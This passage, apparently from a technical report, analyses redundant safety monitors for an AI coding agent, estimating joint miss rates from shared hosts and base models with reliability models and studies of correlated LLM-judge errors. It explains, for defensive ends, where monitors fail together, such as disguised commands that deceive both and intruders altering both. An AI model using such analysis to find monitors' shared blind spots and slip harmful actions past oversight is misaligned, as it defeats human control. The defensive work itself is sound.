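- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

Other combinations share fewer weaknesses. Representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken concepts such as honesty, is vulnerable mainly to early pretence and poor generalisation. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, could expose the pretence but has several weaknesses that representation engineering lacks. Dung and Mai therefore recommend more research on combining them and argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails under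 different conditions.

The same preference makes sense when choosing a partner for monitor A, which misses 1% of harmful actions. If the partner misses 1% overall but half of the actions A misses, both monitors miss 0.5% of harmful actions. If it misses 5% overall and 5% of the actions A misses, both miss only 0.05%.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it is limited as evidence about monitors because they deliberately excluded monitoring and studied techniques that shape the model itself. Two techniques can also be vulnerable to the same condition without failing on the same action. The amount of overlap depends partly on how broadly one defines the conditions, since almost any technique could suffer from "dangerous generalisation". This kind of comparison is good for finding possible shared causes of failure, but only measurement can establish how much they matter.

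### Measuring the independence of a pair

For this purpose, Ghanem proposes a ratio that divides how often a checker misses one builder's flaws by how often it misses similar flaws from other sources. If a model that reviews code misses 30% of the flaws written by one coding model and 10% of similar flaws from other sources, the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 means the checker and builder are independent, and a higher ratio means they tend to fail together. The ratio still needs to be measured when they come from different teams or vendors, because two separate companies may license the same model.

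For a pair of monitors, A and B, the developer can take B's miss rate on the harmful actions that A missed and divide it by B's miss rate on all harmful actions. In the baseline design, these rates are 20% and 1%, so the ratio is 20, even though A and B have different hosts, base models and teams.

The reason may simply be that some actions are hard for any monitor to judge. Ghanem's measure builds on a model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985 to explain why separately written programs fail on the same inputs. Suppose that 5% of harmful actions are hard, and that each monitor misses a fifth of the hard ones and none of the rest. Each then misses 1% of all harmful actions. If nothing else connects the monitors, both miss 5% × 20% × 20% = 0.2%, or 20 in 10,000, which is exactly the baseline figure. In general:

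P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses) + covariance

The covariance is positive if B is more likely to miss the actions that A is more likely to miss. Here it accounts for 0.19 of the 0.2 percentage points. A shared base model will probably increase the covariance, because both monitors will then also be more likely to miss actions that are hard only for that model.

Ghanem recommends calculating the ratio, with its statistical uncertainty, separately for each type of flaw, because a pair may be nearly independent on one type and fail together on another. The ratio should also be recalculated whenever either model changes. The test cases should include harmless ones, and the developer should keep all of them secret and replace them regularly so that nobody can tune a system to pass. The paper contains no new experiment, so how well the measure works in practice is still unknown.

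The ratio is also a poor measure of safety on its own. If the developer replaced A and B with worse monitors that each miss 5% and jointly miss 0.5%, the ratio would fall from 20 to 2, while joint misses would rise from 20 to 50 in 10,000. The ratio helps find hidden links, but the equivalence claim still depends on the joint miss rate.

### The completed table for the coding agent

For monitors A and B, the analysis might produce the following table:

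| Item | Shared before? | Shared after? | Fault it could carry | Would anyone notice? | Can it spread between monitors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | No | **Yes** | A crash stops both, or an intruder alters both | A crash, yes; an intruder, perhaps not | Yes, for example if A uses up B's memory |
| Host administrators | No | **Yes** | One careless or stolen account changes both | Only if someone reviews the changes | Yes, through access to the host |
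| Base model | No | **Yes** | Both misread the same disguised action | No, a miss raises no alarm | No, each makes the error separately |
| Model updates | No | **Yes** | A new version weakens both | Only if someone tests it | No, both receive it directly |
| A's verdict | No | **Yes** | B accepts a wrong "allow" | No | Yes, from A to B |
| User's requests | No, only A reads them | **Yes, if A's explanation quotes them** | Text that misleads A also misleads B | No | Yes, from A to B |
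| Rule engine's host | No rule engine | **Yes, if it uses the monitors' host** | The rule engine fails along with the monitors | A crash, yes; an intruder, perhaps not | Yes |
| Threshold settings | No | **Yes, if one file holds both** | One edit weakens both | Only with regular test actions | No, one edit changes both |
| Proposed action | Yes | Yes | A misleading command deceives both | No | No |
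| Written policy | Yes | Yes | Both allow something harmful that the policy permits | Only if someone reviews the policy | No |
| Program that enforces verdicts | Yes | Yes | The agent runs an action despite a block | Only with regular test actions | No, but it can defeat both |

The developer's proposal mentioned only the host, the base model and A's verdict. It listed the monitors' other inputs as unchanged, yet A's explanation could pass the user's words to B. It also kept the teams separate, but whoever administers the shared host can now change both monitors.

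The most awkward finding is that the rule engine, which the developer offered to make up for the lost separation, can fail just when it is needed if it runs on the same host as the monitors. The Certification Management Team warns engineers to make sure that one error cannot affect both a function and the monitor meant to catch its failures, and the same caution applies here. The developer could instead run the rule engine on the machine that enforces the verdicts, since the agent cannot act when that machine is down.

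Some of the other links are also easy to remove. A can send B only one of three words ("allow", "doubtful" or "block") with no explanation, so that no user text reaches B. Separate teams can keep the two thresholds in separate files. The developer can pin the model version and test each new one before using it. Making the agent stop unless both monitors answer protects against many different crashes, including ones nobody has thought of.

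Each repair can introduce new errors, so the developer should add it to the table and ask the same questions about it. For any remaining weakness, the Certification Management Team expects an explanation of why further protection would be impractical. After these repairs, the relaxed design is weaker than the baseline mainly because an intruder or a careless administrator on the shared host could alter both monitors, and because both could misread the same action. The developer still has to estimate how many more harmful actions would get through as a result.

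## Calculating what lost separation costs

Engineers have several methods for estimating how many more failures get through when separation is weakened, and four of them are useful for AI monitors. These four need different data and suit different shared causes of failure. If two monitors are independent and each misses a share p of harmful actions, both will miss a share p² of them, which is 0.01% when p is 1%.

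### Correlation between the monitors' misses

The simplest method adds a correction to p²:

P(both miss) = p² + φp(1 − p)

Here φ is the correlation between the two monitors' misses. It is 0 if the monitors are independent and 1 if they always miss the same actions, in which case the formula gives p, the miss rate of a single monitor.

With p = 1% and φ = 0.1, the joint miss rate is 0.01% + 0.1 × 0.99%, or about 0.11%, roughly eleven times the 0.01% expected under independence. To get back to 0.01% by improving the monitors alone, the developer would have to cut each one's miss rate from 1% to about 0.1%. Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the chance that B misses an action A has missed from 1% to about 11%.

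To measure φ, the developer runs both monitors on the same harmful actions and counts the misses. In the baseline design, each monitor misses 100 actions in 10,000, including 20 that both miss, so φ = (0.2% − 0.01%) / 0.99%, or about 0.19. A developer without such data could start from the values researchers have measured for AI judges.

If monitors A and B have different miss rates, pA and pB, the formula uses pA × pB in place of p² and √(pA(1 − pA) × pB(1 − pB)) in place of p(1 − p). The highest possible φ is then below 1. If A misses 1% of harmful actions and B misses 5%, for example, φ cannot exceed about 0.44. At that value B misses everything that A misses, so a correlation that looks moderate can mean that the second monitor catches no harmful actions that A misses.

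With three or more monitors, individual miss rates and φ are not enough to calculate how often all of them miss together. If three monitors each miss 1% and every pair jointly misses 20 in 10,000, all three could jointly miss between 0 and 20 in 10,000. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on the reliability of AI agents built from several components, points out that individual failure rates and φ also do not determine how often at least two of three components fail.

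Correlation also has the benefit of reducing how many harmless actions the monitors block. Either monitor can block an action, so a harmless action goes ahead only if both allow it. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* shows that when every component has to succeed, positive correlation makes success more likely. Two independent monitors that each wrongly block 0.4% of harmless actions together block about 0.8%, but with φ = 0.5 they block only about 0.6%. This benefit can mislead the developer because users would notice fewer interruptions within days, while the extra joint misses could stay hidden for months.

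### The share of failures with a common cause

Engineers who assess redundant hardware often use the beta factor, β, the share of one component's failures that also affect the others. For two monitors, β divides the miss rate into a part with a common cause, βp, and an independent part, (1 − β)p:

P(both miss) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 1% and β = 2%, the joint miss rate is 0.02% + 0.0096%, or about 0.03%, three times the rate under independence. With β = 10%, the rate is about 0.11%, and common causes account for more than 90% of it.

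This method assumes that a common cause always makes every component fail. That is true of a host crash, but not of an ambiguous action that each monitor has a one-in-five chance of missing.

The best source for β is a record of past faults. If monitor A has failed 50 times, and on five of those occasions the same fault also stopped B, β is around 10%. But redundant systems rarely have enough failures to count, so engineers often estimate β from a checklist. The International Electrotechnical Commission publishes a well-known one in IEC 61508-6, part of its standard for electronic safety systems. In a draft of that document, IEC (1997) gives points for each defence a system has. For the electronics that make the decisions, the points include:

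| Defence | Points |
|---|---|
| Separate routes for all signal cables | 3 |
| Separate circuit boards | 4 |
| Separate cabinets | 3 |
| Different electrical technologies | 7 |
| Designers trained in common-cause failures | 5 |
| Maintainers trained in common-cause failures | 5 |
| Tests against heat, vibration, interference and similar influences | 20 |

The total score determines β. Decision electronics with fewer than 45 points get a β of 5%, which falls to 2% at 45 points, to 1% at 70 and to 0.5% at 120. The values for sensors and actuators are at least twice as high, ranging from 10% down to 1%.

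Separation is one of eight categories, so a designer can give up points there and regain them elsewhere. For example, moving two circuit boards into one cabinet loses three points, and training the designers can gain five. Such trades are dangerous because training will not stop a fire in the shared cabinet from destroying both boards.

Because β is set by score band, losing separation may also leave it unchanged. A system with 59 points that gives up all ten points for separation keeps its β of 2%, while a system with 50 points that does the same moves from 2% to 5%. To limit such trades, IEC strongly recommends that each category contribute at least a twentieth of the total score. The first system, left with 49 points, would need about 2.5 of them to come from separation, but none would.

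Frequent automatic tests can justify a lower β for the failures they detect, but only if the system reaches a safe state before the fault affects the remaining components. Regular test actions for monitors would likewise justify a lower β only if a failed test stopped the agent.

The draft's questions allow only yes-or-no answers. *Appendix 10. Scoring Criteria for BETAPLUS Common Cause Model*, in *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk*, gives a similar scheme in which engineers can award part of the points. That would suit partial measures such as separate virtual machines on one host.

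The scores have a weak basis. The IEC draft says its drafters relied on engineering judgement because they had no data on common-cause failures to calibrate the tables. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) reports finding no explanation of the scores in the 2010 edition. It also describes a method that bases the maximum β on a company's safety culture, from 10% where it is strong to 30% where it is poor.

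AI developers should not borrow these values. Even in the 2010 edition, the method is meant for hardware-related failures (IEC, 2010). To account for the 20 joint misses in the baseline, monitors A and B would need a β of about 19%, almost twice the highest value in the draft's table. A developer who assumed 2% would expect only three joint misses. Developers could still use the checklist as a pattern for one about monitors, with questions about base models, credentials and update schedules. The scores would remain guesses until someone compared them with recorded failures.

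### Actions that are hard for every monitor

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed how to calculate the joint failures that come from hard cases alone. They considered all the programs that separate teams might write to the same specification and defined θ(x) (theta) as the share that would fail on input x. For monitors, θ(x) is the chance that a randomly picked monitor misses action x.

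Two monitors picked separately both miss action x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all harmful actions, this gives:

P(both miss) = average of θ² = p² + σ²

Here p is the average of θ, and σ² (sigma squared) is its variance, which measures how much difficulty differs between actions. The result equals p² only if every action is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26% of the time instead of 25%, although neither coin affects the other.

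The effect is much larger when a few actions are very hard. Suppose each monitor misses 0.1% of the easy actions, which make up 95% of the total, and 20% of the hard ones, which make up 5%:

| Actions | Share of all harmful actions | Missed by each monitor | Missed by both, as a share of all harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Hard | 5% | 20% | 0.2% |
| All | 100% | 1.1% | 0.2% |

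Independent monitors with the same overall miss rate would jointly miss 0.012%, so the true joint rate is about 17 times higher. Almost all the joint misses occur on hard actions.

In this example φ is about 0.17, although the monitors share nothing. A developer who measures φ = 0.17 cannot tell from that number alone whether the monitors have a common fault or some actions are just hard. The correlation can also rise without safety falling. If the developer eliminated every miss on easy actions, φ would rise to 0.19 while joint misses stayed at 20 in 10,000.

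This result helps the case for relaxing separation, because the relaxed design only has to match the separated baseline's rate of about 20 joint misses in 10,000, which is much easier than matching the one expected under ideal independence. The money saved on separation might also do more good if spent on better instructions or training. If these halved each monitor's miss rate on hard actions, joint misses would fall from 20 to 5 in 10,000. But this argument applies only to misjudged actions, since separate hosts still prevent most joint failures that start with a host fault.

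The same case can also be harder for one monitor than for another. Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) allows for this by letting an input's difficulty depend on the method used to develop the program. For monitors A and B, the joint miss rate is then pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB), the covariance formula used earlier to compare the pair. The covariance is zero if what is hard for A is unrelated to what is hard for B, and it can be negative. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* concludes that components deliberately made different could in theory do better than independent ones. For example, if A missed only disguised commands and B missed only commands aimed at the wrong system, they would have no joint misses.

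Designers usually have to require such differences. Two teams that are free to choose may both pick the most popular base model.

The developer can estimate θ by running several monitors on each harmful action, several times each because a language model's verdict can vary from run to run. The estimate describes an average over possible monitors, and Eckhardt and Lee emphasise that a particular pair can do better or worse. The calculation also assumes that the monitors' misses are related only through the difficulty of the actions. If the monitors share a host or receive each other's verdicts, the calculation will underestimate how often they miss the same action.

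A majority vote needs extra care. In a hypothetical example by Eckhardt and Lee, a program fails on average twice in 10,000 runs. If failures were independent, five voting programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but because some inputs are harder than others, it takes 17. Adding voters can even make the system less reliable if there are inputs on which more than half of the possible programs fail. When any single monitor can block an action, adding monitors cannot increase joint misses.

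### A simple check that may have no faults

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplying two probabilities is legitimate, but it requires one component to be so simple that it may have no faults. They had in mind designs like the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where a complex software system and a much simpler hard-wired one can each shut down the reactor.

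The probability that both fail when needed is then at most:

pA × pB

Here pA is the probability that the complex component fails on a given occasion. The other factor, pB, is the probability that the simple component is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one possible occasion. The difficulty of a case no longer links the two probabilities, because a hard case may make the complex component fail but does not affect whether the simple one contains a fault. The bound is conservative because it treats an imperfect simple component as if it failed every time the complex one did.

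An assessor's doubts about the two components may still be connected. For instance, a failure of the complex component in testing may suggest that the developers misunderstood the requirements for both. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for everything that could defeat both:

P(both fail) ≤ C + PA × PB

The capital letters stand for the assessor's best estimates. In their example, C is 1 in 100,000, PA is 1 in 1,000 and PB is 1 in 100, so the total is about 2 in 100,000. If better components made PA and PB ten times smaller, the total would fall by only about half, because C would stay the same.

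An assessor who has only confidence levels can use a rule that Littlewood and Rushby summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Someone who is 95% sure that pA is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% sure that pB is below 1 in 10,000 can be 85% sure that the joint failure rate is below 1 in 100 million.

No language model monitor could be called perfect, because one observed miss disproves the claim. The claim might be credible for a rule-based check that enforces an exact, narrow rule in very short code, if someone has proved that the code follows the rule and tests have found no failures. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of PB between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for well-verified software. If a test reveals a failure, they would have the developer replace the whole component rather than repair it, because a repair cannot restore the claim of perfection.

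The developer's rule engine, which blocks commands on a fixed list, is a doubtful candidate. An agent can delete the same data with a script or a program it has just written, so the engine may block every listed command and still miss the deletion. A check inside the database that blocks any deletion of customer records lacking a signed approval would be a better candidate, because it acts on the deletion itself, however the agent requests it.

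A monitor can follow its rule perfectly and still cause harm if the rule is wrong. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor had worked exactly as specified. A strict rule for a coding agent might likewise block an urgent repair during an outage.

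### The cost of the shared host

The beta factor suits change 1, because a host fault affects everything on the host. In the earlier example, an 18-hour outage about once every four years lets through an average of five harmful actions a year. On a shared host, β for such faults is 100%, and no score for training or testing can lower it. On separate hosts, β is the share of faulty updates that reach both:

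| Arrangement | β for host faults | Harmful actions let through per year while both monitors are down |
|---|---|---|
| Separate hosts, updates carefully staggered | 2% | 0.1 |
| Separate hosts, updates less carefully staggered | 10% | 0.5 |
| Shared host | 100% | 5 |

When only one of two separate hosts is faulty, the other monitor still works, and its ordinary misses add about 0.1 a year.

The claim for change 1 allows one more harmful action a year than the baseline. To stay within that limit, the developer has to shorten the outage, because stopping the agent unless both monitors answer does not help with this fault, in which both answer wrongly. At one fault every four years, each outage can last about 3.5 hours. If the developer sends each monitor a harmless test action that it should reject every hour, and stops the agent when a monitor approves one, the faults let through at most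 about 0.3 harmful actions a year.

That leaves about 0.7 a year for takeovers. If an intruder who controlled the host got 20 harmful actions through before anyone noticed, takeovers would have to happen less than about once every 30 years. The company's records don't go back far enough to show this, and β is no substitute for them because an intruder chooses when and how to attack. The calculation therefore supports sharing the host when only accidental faults are considered, but it does not show whether the risk of a takeover is acceptable.

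### The cost of the shared base model

Change 2 affects how the monitors judge actions, so φ and θ are more useful here. The claim allows 22 joint misses in 10,000 with the rule engine off. If each monitor still misses 1%, φ can rise only from 0.19 to 0.21. At φ = 0.3 the pair would jointly miss 31 in 10,000, and at φ = 0.5 it would miss about 50.

How far φ rises depends on why the monitors jointly miss 20 in 10,000 actions in the baseline, and at least two explanations fit the figures. First, 5% of actions may be hard for both base models, with each monitor missing a fifth of them. Sharing a model then adds no new hard actions, and joint misses stay at 20. Second, each model may find 2.5% of actions hard, with only half of these hard for both, and each monitor may miss 40% of the actions that are hard for its model. Each monitor still misses 1% of all actions, and together they miss 1.25%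 × 40% × 40%, or 20 in 10,000. If they share a model, the full 2.5% is hard for both monitors, and joint misses double to 40.

| Situation | Joint misses in 10,000 before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both base models find the same actions hard | 20 | 20 |
| Half the actions that are hard for one model are hard for the other | 20 | 40 |
| The shared model always leads both monitors to the same verdict | 20 | 100 |

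Only the first situation meets the limit of 22. Before building anything, the developer can check which situation is closest by giving both base models the same instructions and comparing which harmful actions each misses. But if the shared model makes the same mistake whenever it sees the same command, an estimate of joint misses based on difficulty alone will be too low, and the actual figure could be as high as 100.

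A and B would still each read some inputs that the other doesn't, which gives some protection. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes Tandem computers that ran two copies of the same software and survived 82% of software failures, because the copies were rarely in exactly the same state. In another experiment, researchers reran faulty programs on slightly different inputs, and the chance of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99% depending on the fault. The differences between A's and B's inputs might therefore help a great deal or hardly at all. They will probably help least when the misleading part is the proposed action, which both monitors read.

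The rule engine cannot support the claim for change 2, because it is off during the test. But suppose the assessor had agreed in advance to judge only the complete design, with its limit of 25 in 10,000, and the host accounted for one of those 25. If the two monitors jointly missed 40 in 10,000, the rule engine would have to stop at least 16 of them. If the assessor sees a 1% chance that the engine is imperfect, the engine would have to cover about 40% of the actions that both monitors miss.

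The share of all harmful actions that the engine blocks matters much less than the share of joint misses it blocks. An engine might block 60% of harmful actions but only 10% of those that both A and B miss, because most of the commands on its list are obvious ones that A and B already catch. The complete design would then let through about 36 in 10,000 harmful actions, counting only misjudged actions.

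## How often AI models make the same mistakes

Several research groups have measured how often AI models err together when they write programs, answer exam questions or grade text. They found that models from different suppliers share many mistakes. But models err often on most of these tasks, so a developer cannot apply a value of φ (the correlation between two monitors' misses) from these studies to rare harmful actions.

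### Programs written to one specification

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) summarises that experiment and repeats it with AI. In the original, 27 students at two universities worked without communicating, and each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on one million random inputs. The programs failed together significantly more often than independence would predict, mostly because of a few kinds of faults in how they handled geometry.

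Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, language model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed all 200 tests, and 27 of those had no failures on the next million inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several suppliers' models. Both programs failed at least once in 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. This happened in 65% of the pairs from the same coding agent and 55% of the pairs from different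 ones, so using different agents made identical failures only slightly less common.

Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues had every possible group of three programs decide by majority vote, the mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of this improvement is due to one very bad program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the mean for a single program would have been about 173. Voting works well against a fault of this kind because the other two programs usually outvote the bad one, but it doesn't work against the circle mistake, since two programs that share it outvote the one that is right. The worst groups failed on 419 inputs.

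The experiment covers one specification, with one program from each combination. A second run would produce somewhat different counts. The specification is decades old, so the models' training data may include discussions of it.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared many more models, using the answers to multiple-choice questions that two public leaderboards had collected. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer:

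| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

On HuggingFace, two models agreed about 7 percentage points more often if the same company had made both, and 8 points more often if they had the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often, while coming from the same company added only 2 points. In a third test, 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, and the effect of coming from the same company was too small to distinguish from chance.

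Models from different suppliers can also be closely related. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

Two monitors that both miss a harmful action always give the same wrong answer, "allow", because a monitor has only two verdicts. The developer needs to know how often both miss, and the 60% figure does not measure this joint miss rate.

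Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that comes closer. Two accurate models agree on most questions just because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models would agree if they had the same accuracies as the two being compared. A κ (kappa) of 0 means that the models agree as often as chance predicts, 1 means that they always agree, and a negative value means that they agree less often than chance predicts. Goel and colleagues also account for each model's confidence. Two models that are 99% and 51% sure of the same answer count as less similar than two that are both 99% sure of it.

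Monitors A and B each miss 100 of 10,000 harmful actions, and 20 of those are missed by both. They give the same verdict on 98.4% of harmful actions, only slightly more than the 98.02% expected from independent monitors with the same miss rates. So κ is 0.38 / 1.98, or about 0.19. This equals φ, as it always does when two monitors have the same miss rate and can only allow or block.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model, made by Meta, did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Marking answers is different from checking actions,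 but the result makes it more plausible that a monitor would be lenient towards an agent built on a similar model. Like Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

### Nine judges worth about two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured φ directly for nine models from seven developers. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. One hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct. By that standard, the models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs.

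The average φ across the 36 possible pairs of models was 0.39. Kohli converts this into an effective number of votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is their average correlation. The idea comes from survey sampling. Averaging several independent votes cancels out much of their random error, but correlated votes cancel out less of it. The formula gives the number of independent votes that would cancel out as much. If φ is 0, nine judges count as nine votes, and if φ is 1 they count as one. For Kohli's judges:

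9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.13 = 2.18

Adding more judges of the same sort would help very little. Five provide about 1.96 effective votes, and no number of them could provide more than 1/φ, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would all be wrong on roughly one item in 25,000. Agreement between the judges was therefore weaker evidence of a correct answer than agreement between independent judges would be. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. A majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% in a simulation with independent judges.

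Some of these errors may be matters of opinion. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 were among the third on which people disagreed most. To test whether such ambiguity explains the correlation, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed about equally. If ambiguity were the main cause, φ would have stayed high, but it fell to 0.06. However, some items may be easy for people but hard for every language model, and the shuffling would not reveal them.

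Rewording the question, reversing the order of the labels or adding some randomness to the answers left the number of effective votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike, reducing the number to 1.94. In a different task, choosing the better of two answers, the panel was right 93% of the time but had only 1.99 effective votes.

Kohli's figures also show that knowing which companies developed two models is little help in predicting how correlated their mistakes are. Pairs from the same developer had an average φ of about 0.44, against 0.39 for pairs from different developers, though this comparison is weak because only two pairs shared a developer. The three highest correlations were all between models from different developers, led by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. The lowest, 0.16, was between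 the same Gemini model and Meta's Llama 4 Scout.

### Larger panels and a different kind of judge

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the exercise with 32 newer models from ten developers. They used Kohli's three sources of test items and calculated the panel's effective size in three ways. The first is Kohli's formula, which uses only whether each answer is right or wrong. The second is the number of randomly chosen people needed to reproduce the full spread of human answers as accurately as the panel does. The third is the number of people whose errors would differ from one another as much as the panel's do. They also had a partly different set of 32 models label 1,000 online comments as toxic or not.

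| Task | Right or wrong | Spread of human answers | Variety of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 2.0 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.2 | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 2.0 | 3.4 | 6.5 |
| Toxic comments | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.8 |

One panel can therefore count as two votes or more than six, depending on the question. The first column is the most relevant to monitors, because a monitor either catches a harmful action or misses it. The toxicity task is the closest of the four to monitoring and has the lowest figures.

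Solving Kohli's formula for φ gives an average of 0.43 to 0.49 for the 32 judges on the first three tasks, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for Kohli's nine judges. This fits the finding that better models make more similar mistakes. But the larger panel also included several models from most of its developers, which may explain some of the increase.

Li and colleagues also looked for better panels of five or seven judges by starting with the most accurate judges and replacing one or two. In all eight cases they found a panel that was slightly more accurate and whose errors were 25% to 56% more varied by the third measure. The judges they removed were among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. Strong judges that made the same mistakes had added little to the panel beyond what the others provided. The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Li and colleagues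 chose and evaluated the panels on the same items.

Both of these studies used general-purpose language models as judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether a judge with a different design makes different mistakes. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. It is much cheaper and faster than a language model judge, so it would be an attractive first monitor. The paper compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language models on nine sets of graded material, including essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers.

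On the 84 wrong grades of which Jev was most confident, the language models gave the same wrong grade in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected from their usual error patterns. For the Decider, the figures were 86% and 48%. The exception was a set of learners' essays, where the language models repeated the Decider's most confident wrong grades no more often than expected. They were still wrong every time, often because they gave an even lower grade.

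Human graders had disagreed about most of Jev's confident errors, so some of these errors are debatable. Part of the overlap may also come from training. The Decider's developers used an OpenAI model to label some of its training data, and one of the three judges was from the same model family. Jev's developer has not disclosed Jev's training data.

These results are reason for caution about the common practice of saving money by having a cheap monitor decide the clear cases and pass only the doubtful ones to an expensive monitor. The expensive monitor never checks the cheap monitor's confident mistakes, and might well repeat them if it did. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated such arrangements and found that they cut costs but were at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even when the rule for passing on cases was chosen with hindsight.

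### Where the studies disagree

Ron and colleagues conclude that redundancy is useful, while Kohli's panel barely improved on its best member. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) reports a similarly poor result for voting. The majority vote beat the group's best member in only 10% of the 4,060 possible groups of three from 30 language models. The figure rose to 19% when Kim picked each group's best member on half of the questions and tested the group on the other half.

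Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Ron and colleagues compared their groups with the average program. No group could have beaten the best program, because 27 never failed. Kohli's panel did improve on its average judge, with an error rate of 28% instead of 32%. A developer should compare the pair with the best monitor if they know which one that is, but may reasonably compare it with the average if they cannot tell.

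Redundancy can also do more than the voting results suggest when any monitor can block an action. In Kohli's test, at least one judge was right on 949 of the 1,000 items, while the best judge alone was right on 718. In every group that Kim formed, some member correctly answered a question that the best member got wrong. A majority vote often discards that answer, whereas a single monitor's objection is enough to stop an agent. However, letting any monitor block an action also causes more false alarms. Some of Kohli's judges were right and others wrong on 659 items, so stopping the work whenever one judge objected would interrupt it very often.

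The studies also differ on whether choosing models for their diversity helps. Li and colleagues improved their panels this way, but Kim found that many measures of diversity mostly reflect how inaccurate the models are. One of the five measures Kim examined, the share of questions that at least one of two models gets wrong, tracked the models' average error rate almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99). A developer who chose monitors by this score would tend to pick the least accurate ones. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by accepting only panels that were also more accurate.

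After Kim adjusted for accuracy, the only measure consistently related to the benefit of voting was the share of questions that both models in a pair get wrong, which corresponds to the joint miss rate. The relationship was modest and weaker on hard questions, but it supports asking a developer for the joint miss rate rather than a diversity score.

Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer had a clear effect on how often models on the HuggingFace leaderboard made the same mistakes, while Kohli found a small effect. The studies used different tasks and measures, and Kohli estimated the effect from only two pairs. Both found that models from different developers still make many of the same mistakes.

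### From frequent errors to rare misses

None of these studies tested monitors on an agent's harmful actions. Most also involve far more errors than a good monitor makes, and φ can change greatly with the error rate.

Suppose two judges each get 300 of 1,000 items wrong, and the correlation between their errors (φ) is 0.39. They then share about 172 errors, roughly twice the 90 expected if their errors were independent. Suppose both judges then improve until each gets 10 items wrong. If the remaining errors come from a shared fault, both judges will get the same 10 items wrong, and φ will be 1. If the shared errors were the ones that disappeared, φ will be about 0. The earlier φ of 0.39 is not enough to predict which will happen.

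For two monitors that each miss 1% of harmful actions, the range is wide:

| Assumption | φ | Joint misses in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The remaining misses are independent | 0 | 1 |
| The monitors' suspicion scores follow bell curves with an unchanged correlation | 0.17 | 18 |
| φ stays at the judges' level | 0.39 | 40 |
| The remaining misses are all the same | 1 | 100 |

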